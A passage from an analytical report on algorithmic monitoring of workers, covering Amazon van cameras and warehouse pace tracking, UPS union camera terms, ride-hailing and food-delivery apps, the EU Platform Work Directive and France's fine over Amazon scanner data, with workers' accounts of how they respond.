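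A driver called Madeline told DAIR that the company wanted drivers to brake hard as soon as a light turned yellow, no matter what was behind them, so that the camera could not record a red-light violation. Under the 2021 rules, running one red light counted as much as missing ten stop signs, so this advice made sense for protecting the score. But braking hard makes a rear-end collision more likely, and the driver may still lose points, because Amazon also requires a phone app called Mentor that scores braking and speeding.

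Another driver, Pablo, braked hard to avoid a truck coming the wrong way down the lane. The camera footage convinced the subcontractor that Pablo had done nothing wrong, which is the benefit carriers promise from cameras. But the braking sensor had lowered Pablo's Mentor score from 850 to about 650, and the footage did not change the score because the two systems worked separately. The manager did not know how to restore it.

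### Safe scores and fast deliveries

Amazon also measures speed. In Schneider and colleagues' survey, about 60 percent of Amazon's drivers said a device gave them feedback on their pace more than once a week, about the same share as among its warehouse workers. Strategic Organizing Center's *The Worst Mile* (2022) cites a driver in Indianapolis who knew at least 15 colleagues dismissed for low rankings on delivery speed and completion. It also cites a lawsuit in which a subcontractor said the load at peak times was 350 to 400 packages per van per day. In a ten-hour shift with no breaks, that leaves 90 to 103 seconds for each package. Both accounts come from people in dispute with Amazon, and the center is a coalition of unions that includes the Teamsters, who are trying to organise the drivers.

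Many safe habits take time that the delivery targets do not clearly allow for. A driver who makes 150 stops a day and spends four seconds at each one unbuckling and buckling a seat belt loses ten minutes, enough to deliver about six packages at the pace described in the lawsuit. Vice reported in 2021 that some subcontractors had encouraged drivers to switch off the Mentor app to meet their delivery targets. A driver in Kentucky said that most colleagues at one company covered the camera with stickers, and that managers did not ask about it because they cared only about getting the packages out.

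Nobody knows how common it was across the fleet for drivers to cover their cameras. Covering a camera reduced the number of recorded events without changing how anyone drove. It also left the driver without the kind of footage that cleared Pablo. Managers who ignored the practice resembled the trucking companies that tolerated altered logs.

Injury records do not show that the cameras made the job safer. Amazon began installing them early in 2021. The Strategic Organizing Center identified 201 subcontractors, about a tenth of the total, that had sent injury data for that year to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration. They reported 18.3 injuries per 100 full-time workers, up from 13.3 in 2020. The rate for the rest of the delivery industry in 2021 was 7.6.

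The cameras probably did not cause the increase. The center notes that injuries in 2020 were unusually low, probably because Amazon relaxed some production quotas during the pandemic. Injuries also rose by about 14 percent among workers in Amazon's delivery stations, who sort packages and do not drive. And most injuries to drivers happen outside the van. Colorado's largest workers' compensation insurer found in 2020 that falls, strains and dog bites were each more common among these drivers than vehicle accidents. Cameras that monitor driving can do little to prevent a fall on the steps when the next delivery is due in 90 seconds. Amazon's accident rate could therefore have halved, as the company claims, while total injuries rose.

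Later figures are lower but cover only New York City. The New York City Comptroller found 9.8 injuries per 100 workers at 36 known subcontractors in 2023 and 8.6 at 42 in 2024. With about 300 injuries a year, a drop of that size could be due to chance. The courier industry's statewide rate was 7.2 in 2023.

### Smart glasses for the walk to the door

In October 2025 Amazon showed glasses that could extend its technology to the work drivers do outside the van, which the van cameras miss. The glasses switch on when the driver parks and display directions and delivery instructions, so the driver does not need to look at a phone. Fortune (2025) reports that Amazon wants later versions to detect pets in customers' yards and warn drivers who leave a package at the wrong address.

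Both functions could help drivers, who often trip or meet dogs. They also require the device to record where the driver is and what is in front of them, which is enough to time every walk from van to door. Amazon has not said that it will score drivers this way, but GeekWire notes that the glasses involve Amazon more in running companies it treats as independent.

The glasses were still prototypes at the time. Road to VR's *Amazon is Developing Smart Glasses to Allow Delivery Drivers to Work Hands-free* cites an earlier press report that the rollout could begin as soon as the second quarter of 2026, with a first run of 100,000 units. Amazon confirmed the product but not the schedule, and has apparently not announced a general rollout since.

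### The camera terms at UPS

The parcel company UPS employs its drivers directly, and they belong to the Teamsters union. UPS had begun to install Lytx cameras with one lens facing the road and another facing the driver, according to *UPS Installs On-Truck Surveillance Cameras* by Teamsters for Democratic Union, a reform group within the union. The union then negotiated over the cameras. Its members ratified a new contract on 22 August 2023 (Hadero and Ott, 2023, *UPS drivers are rolling in dough as union spikes the ball*).

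The Teamsters (2023) summarise the terms for members. UPS may not use driver-facing cameras and must prove to the union that it has disabled them. It may keep road-facing cameras but may not use them for discipline, and it may not discipline anyone "based solely on technology". It must also meet the union at least 45 days before any proposed change in technology. The Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, went further, telling Solomon of FreightWaves that UPS could not use data from any technology to discipline drivers.

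The word "solely" makes the protection narrower than O'Brien described. A manager with other evidence, such as a customer's complaint, can presumably still use the data. Teamsters for Democratic Union's *Technology & Discipline* adds that UPS has dismissed drivers for "dishonesty" over routine practices, such as recording an attempted delivery for a package they had missed, and that the new language will not prevent this.

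The ban on cameras also allows UPS to fit Lytx sensors that detect distracted driving and alert the driver. The World Socialist Web Site (2025), which is hostile to both the company and the union leadership, argues that these sensors are really cameras. Lytx has confirmed that they record no audio or video, according to Teamsters for Democratic Union's *Outward Cameras and In-Cab Sensors*. The contract bars UPS from using them to identify, coach or discipline drivers, except during training or the 30-day qualifying period.

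Teamsters for a Democratic Union says the sensors provide no data to management, but members in some areas report that managers have called them into the office about sensor alerts. Managers may be receiving some information from the sensors or learning of the alerts in another way. The group advises drivers to file a grievance, a formal complaint under the union contract. Amazon's subcontracted drivers generally cannot do this because few have a union.

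There are no public figures on how the terms have affected crashes or dismissals at UPS. The contract allows in-cab alerts but bars coaching experienced drivers based on them, although coaching was the part that worked in the NIOSH trial. The comparison is imperfect because the UPS sensors respond to distraction itself, unlike the NIOSH lights. Still, UPS drivers may have given up some safety benefit for privacy and protection from discipline.

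Comparing injury rates does not settle the question. The Columbian reports that in 2020 UPS had 9 injuries per 100 workers, against 13.3 among Amazon's subcontracted drivers. The gap predates both Amazon's national camera rollout and the UPS contract, so neither can explain it. The two groups of drivers also differ in pay and experience. In Schneider and colleagues' survey, UPS drivers earned an average of $35 an hour and Amazon's drivers $19. More than half of the UPS drivers had been there for at least ten years, while 46 percent of Amazon's had been there for less than one.

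About 60 percent of UPS drivers said their employer uses technology to monitor the quality of their work, compared with 75 percent of Amazon's drivers. Schneider and colleagues recruited respondents through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and only 279 of them drove for Amazon, some in their own cars. The 15-point gap is too large to be sampling error alone, but the kind of driver who answers such advertisements may differ between the two companies.

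Low pay and short tenure also affect how drivers respond to a camera. A UPS driver whose wage nearly doubles over ten years has a strong reason to stay and file a grievance, while an Amazon driver whose wage hardly rises has more reason to leave. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *For this Amazon van driver, AI surveillance was the final straw* (2021) describes a Denver driver called Vic who had enjoyed the job's autonomy but quit when the cameras came.

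Some drivers stay and want terms like those at UPS, but their legal employer does not control the camera. A subcontractor could promise never to discipline drivers over camera events, but it would still lose its bonus when the events accumulated. Regional officials of the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union rights, have found that drivers in Palmdale, California, and Atlanta may bargain with Amazon itself. The New York City Comptroller warns that the Trump administration may reverse that position. In September 2025 Amazon ended its contract with Cornucopia, a New York subcontractor whose drivers had voted to join the Teamsters, and about 150 people lost their jobs.

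## Ride-hailing and delivery workers managed by an app

Amazon's van drivers have a manager at the subcontractor who may listen to an explanation that Amazon's software doesn't take into account. Uber and Lyft drivers and food-delivery couriers often have no such manager. The companies treat most of them as self-employed. The workers use their own cars or bicycles, choose their own hours, and deal with the company almost entirely through a phone.

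### Oversight without a supervisor

While a driver is logged on, the app tracks the phone's location and uses it to offer nearby passengers. In the mid-2010s, when researchers did the main ethnographies of this work, drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a request, and the app counted refusals and cancellations. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) reports that Uber expected drivers to accept 80 or 90 percent of requests and, in San Francisco, to cancel no more than 5 percent.

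Passengers rate each ride from one to five stars, judging things the location data cannot show. An Uber driver needed an average of about 4.6 over the last 500 rated trips to stay on the app. For a driver with 500 rated trips, each one-star rating instead of a five lowers the average by 0.008 points, so 25 such ratings would take a driver from 4.8 to 4.6. Three would take a beginner with 25 trips from 4.8 to 4.32.

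Ride-hailing companies use pay to influence when and where drivers work. Surge pricing raises fares where requests outnumber drivers, and Uber also offered some drivers a guaranteed hourly wage. A typical guarantee required them to accept 90 percent of requests, complete a trip every hour and stay online for at least 50 minutes of each hour, which is close to working a scheduled shift. The final sanction is deactivation, in which the company blocks the driver's account. One driver in a later study woke up to find that the app would not open. A passenger had reported the driver for falling asleep at the wheel and received a refund, but the driver denied the accusation.

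### What the company knows and drivers do not

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) introduced the phrase "algorithmic management" in *Working with Machines*. They interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers in 13 US cities and 12 passengers, and read 128 posts on drivers' forums. Drivers cooperated with the software when its decisions made sense to them. One accepted pickups as far as 17 miles away, knowing that no other driver was closer. Another refused a request more than ten minutes away, suspecting a GPS error because the map showed three cars beside the passenger. The software assigned rides based on distance and other factors, such as how long a driver had been online, but the app gave no reasons, so drivers could not tell a deliberate assignment from a mistake.

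Some drivers had worked out more of the rules and could avoid distant requests. The others had to either refuse these requests, which lowered their acceptance rate, or drive at a loss. Every refusal lowered the rate equally, whatever the reason, so some women's rates fell because they turned down men without a profile photo at night for safety. Drivers who emailed the company to explain often got no answer.

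Forums gave drivers some of the help they lacked. A new driver worried about a 4.63 rating received about 50 comments within two hours, many with specific advice. When drivers asked why a request had come from across the city, other drivers could offer only sympathy. Nineteen of the 21 drivers worked part-time, which may explain why most were content with how little control they had. One who also drove a taxi preferred the taxi dispatch system, which showed all the requests and let drivers choose.

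Rosenblat and Stark studied about 1,350 items from five forums over nine months and interviewed seven drivers. They focus on information Uber withheld from drivers, especially the destination, which drivers learned only after accepting a ride. A driver in Raleigh described driving 15 minutes to pick up a passenger who was going half a mile. In Savannah, the minimum fare was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20 percent of the rest, leaving the driver at most $3.20 before fuel. Hiding the destination also served a legitimate purpose by preventing drivers from refusing passengers bound for poor neighbourhoods. Uber has since begun to show many US drivers the fare and destination in advance.

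Surge pricing was also hard to use because the rate depended on where the passenger was. A driver who hurried to an area paying 3.5 times the normal fare might get a passenger from a neighboring area at 1.5 times. Drivers who tried to log off sometimes got a message that demand was very high, and some kept driving despite serious fatigue. Forum users are probably more aggrieved than other drivers, as Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge, but the app was designed to hide the destination from every driver.

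Mareike Möhlmann and colleagues interviewed 34 Uber drivers in New York and London and analysed more than 1,000 forum posts between 2015 and 2018. An article on the study, reposted by Awesome Capital (2019), lists constant surveillance as one of the drivers' three consistent complaints. In a 2021 paper, the team distinguished two uses of the software, matching drivers with passengers and controlling how drivers work. This distinction helps explain why drivers found refusing rides so confusing. In a market, people can normally decline a bad offer, but Uber recorded refusals in a score that could count against the driver.

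### How small choices keep drivers online

For a study that ran from 2016 to 2019, Lindsey Cameron, a management researcher at Wharton, drove for a ride-hailing company and interviewed 63 drivers, many of them more than once. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling*, Cameron estimates that a driver who completes a dozen rides in a shift interacts with the software more than a hundred times. Each interaction offers a small but real choice, such as whether to accept a ride or move to a busier area. Cameron argues that these choices produce consent, much as the piece-rate game did among Burawoy's machinists. A driver who refuses several rides in the hope of a better one may feel independent but stays online, which the company needs.

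Drivers played this game in two ways, according to an earlier Knowledge at Wharton account of the research. Some tried to please passengers and enjoyed watching their ratings rise. Others tried to earn the most in the least time, kept conversation short, distrusted the app and built their own tools to track their earnings. Cameron calls the work a "good bad job" because most of the people interviewed liked it or thought it better than their alternatives, even though it was insecure and offered little chance of advancement.

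Minotakis argues that algorithmic management relies on closer surveillance and opaque decisions rather than workers' consent. Turnover partly supports this objection. By Uber's figures, only slightly more than half of the drivers who joined in 2013 were still active a little over a year later, so interviews with current drivers miss many of those who did not consent. The recruiting message may also raise expectations that the job cannot meet. *Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025) contrasts the platforms' talk of entrepreneurship with workers' accounts of their experience.

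### Resistance before, during and after a ride

Cameron and Rahman (2022), in *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, combined Cameron's research with Hatim Rahman's study of a website for freelancers. They found that workers had the most freedom before a job began and less at each later stage, because the customer's rating was getting closer.

Before a ride, drivers screened passengers and dropped those who seemed rude or hurried, accepting a worse cancellation rate to avoid a bad rating. Some instead persuaded the passenger to cancel, which protected the driver's score but could leave the passenger paying a fee. During the ride, a driver who expected a poor rating might end the trip in the app slightly early so that the passenger could not leave one. The driver then lost part of the fare and was not covered by the company's insurance for the last stretch. After the ride, drivers could only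 give the passenger a low rating too, hoping the company would discount both ratings, or file a dispute they expected to lose.

Freelancers bargained more openly. One software developer failed to finish an app, and the customer threatened a bad review. The developer refunded eight hours' pay and withheld the code until the customer gave five stars. This is a plain case of gaming, since future customers would rely on a top rating given for a job that had gone badly.

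Inflated ratings like these are a problem for the company too, but Cameron and Rahman found that the platforms rarely seemed to monitor such conversations. Cameron and Rahman don't report how often workers used each tactic, and the drivers were guessing about some of the effects, such as whether a retaliatory one-star rating helped, which nobody outside the company knew.

Drivers had more success with evidence they collected themselves. A driver near Austin lost half a fare when a passenger complained about the route, then got the money back by sending Uber a dashcam video of the passenger giving directions. These drivers owned the camera and decided when to show the video, whereas Amazon's van drivers must ask someone else to use footage in their favour.

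### Logging off together

Each of these tactics helps one worker, often at the expense of a passenger or another driver. Drivers have also acted together. In 2017 Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson described Uber drivers who used forums to organise simultaneous log-offs, so that the software would detect a shortage and raise the price. In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, did this regularly as flights landed.

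The drivers got higher fares until enough of them came back online. In response to the 2017 study, Uber said that the practice was neither widespread nor allowed, and that it had technical safeguards against it. In 2014, it had warned a driver that cancelling a trip to wait for surge prices could lead to deactivation. There are no public figures on how many log-offs took place or how much drivers earned from them.

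A log-off works best where drivers wait in the same place, because anyone who stays online can take the rides that the others give up. Even a successful log-off doesn't change the pricing formula, the commission or the deactivation rules. *You Can’t Pick Up a Phone and Talk To Someone*, a study of Uber drivers in Australia, attributes the rarity of collective protest partly to algorithmic management. Drivers without a shared workplace or a manager have few people to organise with and nobody to confront.

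Pooling information is a less risky form of cooperation. The drivers in Lee and colleagues' study already warned one another about abusive passengers. Researchers have since built tools that let drivers combine their records of pay and deactivations, as *Beyond Riding* (2025) describes. These records can show whether a pay cut affected everyone, but they don't give drivers the power to reverse it.

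### How fast riders shorten the deadline

In food delivery the software also sets a deadline for each order, and it can shorten later deadlines when riders keep meeting them. Sun Ping's *Your Order, Their Labor* (2019) found that couriers in China developed informal methods to cope with the platforms' algorithms. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu, drawing on Sun's research, reported that the maximum time for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018.

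The companies do not publish their formulas, but a simplified one shows how the loop works. Suppose the software sets the deadline at last month's average delivery time plus three minutes. A delivery takes 30 minutes when riders obey traffic laws, so the deadline is 33. A slow kitchen or a broken lift can easily use up the three spare minutes, and a late delivery costs the rider money. Half of the riders therefore start running red lights, which saves them five minutes on every trip.

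The average falls to 27.5 minutes and the deadline to 30.5. The careful riders, who ride as they did before, now have half a minute to spare. If they start running red lights too, the average falls to 25 minutes and the deadline to 28, and a lawful ride is always late. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because the software records that deliveries have become faster but not whether riders found a better route or ran a red light.

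A rider who slows down alone is penalized and barely changes the average. The machinists in Burawoy's factory avoided this kind of problem by disciplining colleagues who produced too much, but thousands of couriers who have never met cannot easily agree on a maximum pace.

Better routing and a denser network of riders probably account for some of the fall in China's delivery times. Renwu cited police figures showing that a delivery rider was killed or injured in Shanghai every two and a half days, on average, in the first half of 2017. Without the number of riders or trips, we can't tell whether tighter deadlines raised the risk per delivery.

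The companies responded within days of the article. Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, so riders' safety depended on whether customers were willing to wait. Meituan promised riders eight extra minutes. In 2021 Chinese regulators told platforms not to set their standards by the "strictest algorithm". A minimum delivery time based on lawful riding would break the loop, but a fixed allowance only delays it if the estimated delivery time keeps shrinking.

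### Driving data and crashes

*Curb Your Enthusiasm* (Sullivan, 2016), a post by Uber's chief security officer, describes a pilot that used phone sensors to check passengers' complaints about speeding or harsh braking. If the data contradicted the passenger, Uber could protect the driver's rating. The post gives no results.

Susan Athey, Juan Camilo Castillo and Bharat Chandar later analysed such data in *Service Quality in the Gig Economy*. They found that drivers improved when Uber informed them about their past driving, and that the worst drivers improved most. In the NIOSH trial, by contrast, warning lights without coaching had no reliable effect. One possible reason for the difference is that Uber drivers already depended on passengers' ratings, so they could benefit from driving more smoothly. But the study measured driving quality rather than crashes, and ride-hailing drivers do not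 face couriers' delivery deadlines.

For couriers, the evidence comes mostly from surveys. Nicola Christie and Heather Ward of University College London surveyed about 200 people who drove or rode for work in the British gig economy. Forty-two percent said that a collision had damaged their vehicle while they were working, and nearly half said that time pressure could make them break the speed limit. The respondents were self-selected, so their answers cannot give a reliable crash rate, and a survey cannot separate the effect of deadlines from that of long hours in traffic. Platforms could easily run a convincing test by lengthening deadlines for randomly chosen riders and comparing their crashes with those of other riders, but none appears to have published one.

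### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating management by app. Its Platform Work Directive covers an estimated 43 million people who work through apps. According to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), national governments adopted it in October 2024, with only Germany abstaining, and had until 2 December 2026 to write it into their own laws.

Its best-known provision presumes that a worker is an employee when the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The scores and sanctions described above could therefore become evidence against the company that uses them.

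Other provisions bar platforms from processing data on a worker's emotional or psychological state or on private conversations, and from collecting data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them and make decisions about them. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons. Workers can ask for a review of significant decisions and must get an answer within two weeks. Under these rules, the driver who woke up to a blocked app would have had a right to an explanation and to contact with a person who could reverse the decision.

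The directive also forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. This could apply to a delivery deadline that riders can meet only by breaking the law. The rule protects only employees, whereas the limits on data and the right to human review also cover the self-employed. Couriers may therefore need to be recognized as employees before the rule protects them from dangerous deadlines.

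Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline for putting the EU directive on platform work into national law, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. A day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed only three adopters, leaving out Lithuania, and noted that governments that missed the deadline risked fines. Unions fear that some countries will use the new laws to weaken existing protections (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*).

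The delay matters to workers because a directive binds governments, so a courier in a country that has not passed a law cannot normally use it to demand a human review from a private company.

A platform might also keep control of the work without becoming the employer by using subcontractors. In Germany, which has no law yet, many food couriers work for subcontractors, much like Amazon's van drivers. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has asked the federal government for a bill and suggested requiring food-delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a ban on subcontracted labour in the industry. Without a ban, a courier could have an employment contract with a small firm that has no control over the app.

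## Pace tracking in Amazon warehouses and how workers respond

Unlike couriers, warehouse workers usually have a supervisor on the same floor who could walk over and see why someone has stopped, but in Amazon's warehouses the supervisor often learns about the stop from a screen. Workers who shelve, pick and pack goods scan each item as they handle it, and software uses the scan times to calculate how fast they work and how long they pause. Workers who unload trucks or fix problems scan less and have more freedom.

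Much of the public evidence on this tracking comes from *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions (HELP) committee. They worked under Senator Bernie Sanders, a longstanding critic of Amazon. Nearly 500 workers sent in their experiences. Staff did 135 interviews and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers, while Amazon supplied 285 documents. People who write to a senator about their employer are probably unhappier than their colleagues, so their accounts are not a reliable guide to how common a problem is. The written warnings and managers' screens are firmer evidence because they come from Amazon's own systems.

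### Rate, takt time and time off task

The rate is the number of items a worker is expected to handle per hour. It varies by job and building, and can change within the same job in the same building. The table shows rates that workers in Amazon's robotic warehouses reported to the committee, and how many seconds per item each rate allows.

| Job | Target per hour | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|
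| Putting items on shelves (stowing) | up to 350 | 10 |
| Taking items off shelves (picking) | up to 450 | 8 |
| Packing several items in one package | 200 | 18 |
| Sealing small items in envelopes by machine | 600 | 6 |

A worker on the envelope machine repeats the task 5,400 times in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break. Some workers can watch their actual rate on a screen, while others hear about it from a manager, sometimes days later. One packer got a message that she had averaged 262.54 boxes an hour that morning and ranked 8th of 63.

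Takt time is the number of seconds allowed for one task, which Amazon usually measures from one scan to the next. Committee staff touring a warehouse saw timers that reset to zero at each scan. Takt time overlaps with the hourly target but is a separate measure. A screen that managers use to check on stowers shows a target of 250 items an hour and a takt time of 12 seconds. At that pace, 250 items take 50 minutes, which leaves 10 minutes an hour for interruptions such as a jammed conveyor belt or a drink of water. A former packer near St Louis had 37 seconds per box and a target of 80 boxes an hour, which left about 11 minutes.

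One worker said that every pause, including trips to the toilet, counted towards his average time per item, which had to stay at 13 seconds or less. If he took a 10-minute break and had to make up the time within the hour, he would have to average 10.8 seconds per item for the rest of that hour. If he could make it up over nine working hours, 12.8 seconds would be enough. How much faster he had to work after a break therefore depended heavily on the period over which the company took the average.

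Time off task is the time between scans that the system counts as idle. In 2020, Amazon told members of Congress that time off task began to accrue once five minutes or more of unplanned time had passed between scans. In June 2021, the company announced that it would average the measure over a longer period. By 2024, Amazon classed inactivity without a valid reason as "unknown idle time", which became time off task only when it exceeded one hour in a shift.

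If a worker has six unexplained six-minute gaps in a shift, each gap is long enough to count as time off task under the old definition. Under the new one, the worker has 36 minutes of unknown idle time and no time off task. Amazon also disciplines workers for unknown idle time, so the new definition may not protect this worker from discipline.

### From a scan gap to a written warning

On 22 December 2023, an Amazon employee accumulated 48 minutes of unknown idle time between 7:30 a.m. and 12:10 p.m. According to a spreadsheet of disciplinary actions that Amazon gave the committee, the employee told a manager in what the company calls a "seek to understand" conversation that he had needed the toilet several times. The manager exempted 14 minutes for walking there and back in a warehouse of about a million square feet, and checked that the toilets had been open. The employee received a first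 written warning for the remaining 34 minutes.

The exemption covered the walk but not the time in the toilet. A person reviewed the data before the warning, as critics of automated discipline often demand, but the employee still had to account for the gap, and the manager decided which minutes counted. His total was also under an hour, and Amazon's definition of time off task starts at one hour. After a written warning, a worker can quickly receive a final one and then lose their job.

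Another worker told the committee that more than 30 minutes of idle time in a ten-hour shift brought a warning at her warehouse. Time lost to broken conveyor belts or to conversations that managers had started could count towards the total. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The eyes of Amazon* (2022) describes a shelf stower in Michigan called Isaac who got a written warning for about four minutes of idle time. He had felt unwell and gone to get medication and use the toilet at the end of a break.

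In two of the cases in Amazon's spreadsheet, more than ten days passed before a manager told the worker about the consequences. Few people can remember why they stopped scanning for six minutes that long ago, so some workers keep their own records. One times each interruption on a watch, and another carries a notebook.

Supervisors also have targets. Low-level managers in at least several warehouses must talk to the slowest workers every shift, and their own bosses confront them if they don't. One checklist for these talks includes whether the worker takes less than one second to read the screen and identify the number of items. Burawoy's foremen could help their operators, but an Amazon supervisor who wants to overlook a worker's bad day has to explain the warehouse's missed goals to senior managers.

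In March 2020, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining workers for low speed and errors. A company team noticed that managers then wrote up more people for behaviour, attendance and safety. Managers seem to have replaced one kind of write-up with another, although the pandemic itself could have caused more absences and more breaches of new safety rules.

### "No fixed quotas"

Amazon denies that it sets quotas. In 2022 it called the idea "a misconception", and in June 2024 it said that it had no "fixed quotas". The Senate HELP Committee called this word play. It pointed to a 2020 letter in which Amazon described "target performance expectations", and to whiteboards of hourly rates, one of which committee staff saw in a Maryland warehouse. The committee agreed that very little about the targets is fixed, since they vary with the building, the season and the number of packages.

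Amazon told the committee that it compares workers' weekly performance with that of others doing the same job in the same building, and that the slowest 5 percent may face discipline. The rule applies to entry-level workers who have been there for at least 160 hours. In a building with 200 such pickers, ten will be in the slowest 5 percent every week, however fast they all work. Workers therefore can't know in advance what pace will keep them safe from discipline, as they could with a fixed quota.

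The system may also be less harsh than it sounds. According to an internal document from 2020, it singled out people in the bottom 5 percent only if they also worked at half the expected rate or less. A stower with a target of 250 would have had to fall to 125. The committee did not know whether that limit still applied. Amazon says it dismisses very few people this way, and Jade, a former supervisor in California, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that people who tried could meet the targets. But a worker who doesn't know about the limit, or whose manager comes over every hour to ask for more, may feel pressure long before reaching it.

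### France's fine for scanner data

France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million in December 2023. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) objects to three indicators calculated from handheld scanner data. One, called "Stow Machine Gun", signalled an error when someone scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Another recorded scanner inactivity of ten minutes or more, and the third recorded interruptions of one to ten minutes. CNIL ruled that Amazon had no legal basis for them under the EU's data protection law, because employees might have to justify even very short breaks.

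Amazon pressed workers to hurry but also flagged them for scanning too fast. According to CNIL, the company regarded very quick scans as a sign of likely errors. The indicator probably also guarded against gaming, since workers could gain speed at the expense of accuracy by scanning several items in a burst and then shelving them carelessly.

Supervisors could see the time of each scan, the latest error and the number of items a worker had scanned in the last hour, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. Amazon kept the detailed data for 31 days. CNIL accepted that the company needed real-time data to run its warehouses, but thought that weekly totals would be enough for planning, training and appraisals.

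In response to the findings, Amazon said it would switch off the signal for fast scans and raise the threshold for the idle-time alert from 10 to 30 minutes, SecurityWeek reported. Amazon also appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ruled that all three indicators were lawful and cut the fine to €15 million. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*, the court found that the signal for fast scans did not force anyone to work at a particular speed, and that the idle-time alert went off only after more than ten consecutive minutes of inactivity.

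The regulator, CNIL, described the third indicator as recording any interruption of one to ten minutes, while the court described it as covering only the minutes just before and after scheduled breaks. As the court described it, the indicator is much less intrusive, which may explain part of the reversal.

The court upheld CNIL's objection to the 31-day storage period, because Amazon had not shown why it needed each indicator for that long. A French supervisor may therefore still ask about a long gap when it happens, but the company can't keep every detail for a month in case it proves useful. Stricter limits on storage would make it harder to issue warnings like those that reached American workers ten days late. The French alert is also narrower than the American total, which adds up gaps over a shift. It would not have registered any of the employee's trips to the toilet in December 2023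 if each had lasted less than ten minutes.

### The people who watch the video

Amazon has replaced handheld scanners with cameras at some stowing stations. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigated the system by interviewing 33 current and former employees. Three cameras follow the stower's hands, and software records where each item is placed. When the software can't determine this, it sends a clip to a reviewer in India or Costa Rica, who decides whether the item reached the shelf and where.

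Amazon says the software is 95 percent accurate. If that rate applies evenly, a stower who shelves 300 items an hour for nine hours produces about 135 clips a day for someone abroad to check. Only one of the nine stowers interviewed knew that someone abroad might check these clips.

The 21 reviewers interviewed were measured much as the stowers were. An on-screen timer counted how long they spent on each clip, software logged any inactivity, and they had to be right in 95 to 99.5 percent of cases. In one team's ranking, the fastest reviewer had a takt time of 5.7 seconds and the slowest 13, and the bottom four names were in red. Prisha, a former reviewer in Hyderabad, said that even a little gap could send someone to the bottom. Reviewers described headaches, eye pain and worsening eyesight.

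The Bureau's interviewees and Amazon disagree about whether the company also uses the video to discipline stowers. Two former workers said reviewers could report breaches of "stow etiquette". Jade had received reports with photographs of stowers' errors, many of them from the camera system, and said enough errors could lead to a written warning. An Amazon spokesperson said the cameras were only for inventory and that the company did not use them to coach people on etiquette. He also said the Bureau had relied on a handful of anecdotes.

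Stowers changed how they moved. Amazon told them to stay in view of the camera and use "clean and straight movements" so that the software could follow them. Naomi, who worked in Bolton, England, when the system arrived, found that it took away her freedom to work her own way.

### How workers keep up

Committee staff saw the timers and whiteboards, but nearly everything known about how Amazon's workers cope with them comes from the workers' own accounts. The ways workers respond are therefore clearer than how common each one is.

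Workers' simplest response is to adjust their effort to their scores. Rick, who worked in Pennsylvania, told researchers people who saw their scores lagging had to push hard for the rest of the night. Others coped by thinking about something else. Some hoped the machinery would break down, and one worker reportedly placed large packages at an angle so that the conveyor belt stopped and everyone got a rest. Workers get no bonus for going faster than required, and one said managers respond to a good number by asking for a better one. This would give people a reason to hold back, as Burawoy's machinists did, but holding back is risky when the company compares each worker with the rest.

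Software usually decides which order comes next, so workers usually can't raise their rates by choosing easier items. The choice would have mattered to the St Louis packer, who had 37 seconds whether the box held one item or thirty. Alessandro Delfanti's *The Warehouse* (2021), based on research at Amazon's warehouse near Piacenza in Italy, explains why workers depend on the software. Amazon stores goods wherever there is space, and only the software has a complete record of where they are, so even a picker who has worked there for years can't find a book without the scanner. Delfanti argues that the company has in this way taken over knowledge that warehouse workers used to have.

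This also happens outside Amazon. David Gaborieau, a French sociologist, took jobs as a picker in supermarket warehouses, where a recorded voice in a headset gives each instruction and the picker speaks a code to confirm it. *Le nez dans le micro* (2012) describes how pickers had once seen the whole order and could plan how to stack the pallet, but now heard only the next step. Because Gaborieau worked alongside the pickers, this evidence includes direct observation, unlike most of the evidence from Amazon.

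Workers also save time by skipping safety steps that the scanner doesn't record. Amazon requires at least two people to lift anything between 50 and 100 pounds, and tells workers to use a step stool for high shelves. Several workers told the committee that they lifted alone or stretched because they were short of time. "They all know no one does it that way," the St Louis packer said of the official method. If a stower with a target of 250 items an hour needs a stool for one item in ten, and fetching it takes 20 seconds, that adds up to more than eight minutes an hour, nearly all of the ten minutes that a 12-second takt time leaves free. The scanner records only that the item reached the shelf on time, but injury records can help test whether these shortcuts cause harm.

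Cutting toilet breaks is another way to save time. Workers in several warehouses said they were afraid to take them, and one recalled managers telling her to wait for a scheduled break. Amazon says employees may use the toilet whenever they need to.

A worker who leaves the station to help a colleague with a heavy lift may also accumulate unknown idle time, so the rule on lifting depends on someone risking a worse record for no personal gain. One worker asked how likely anyone was to take that risk.

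Workers who have had enough can quit, or take the rest of a shift off without pay, which Amazon sometimes offers. Sara, who worked in South Carolina, described people who "run out the door" when they get the time off.

### Consent, fear and opposition

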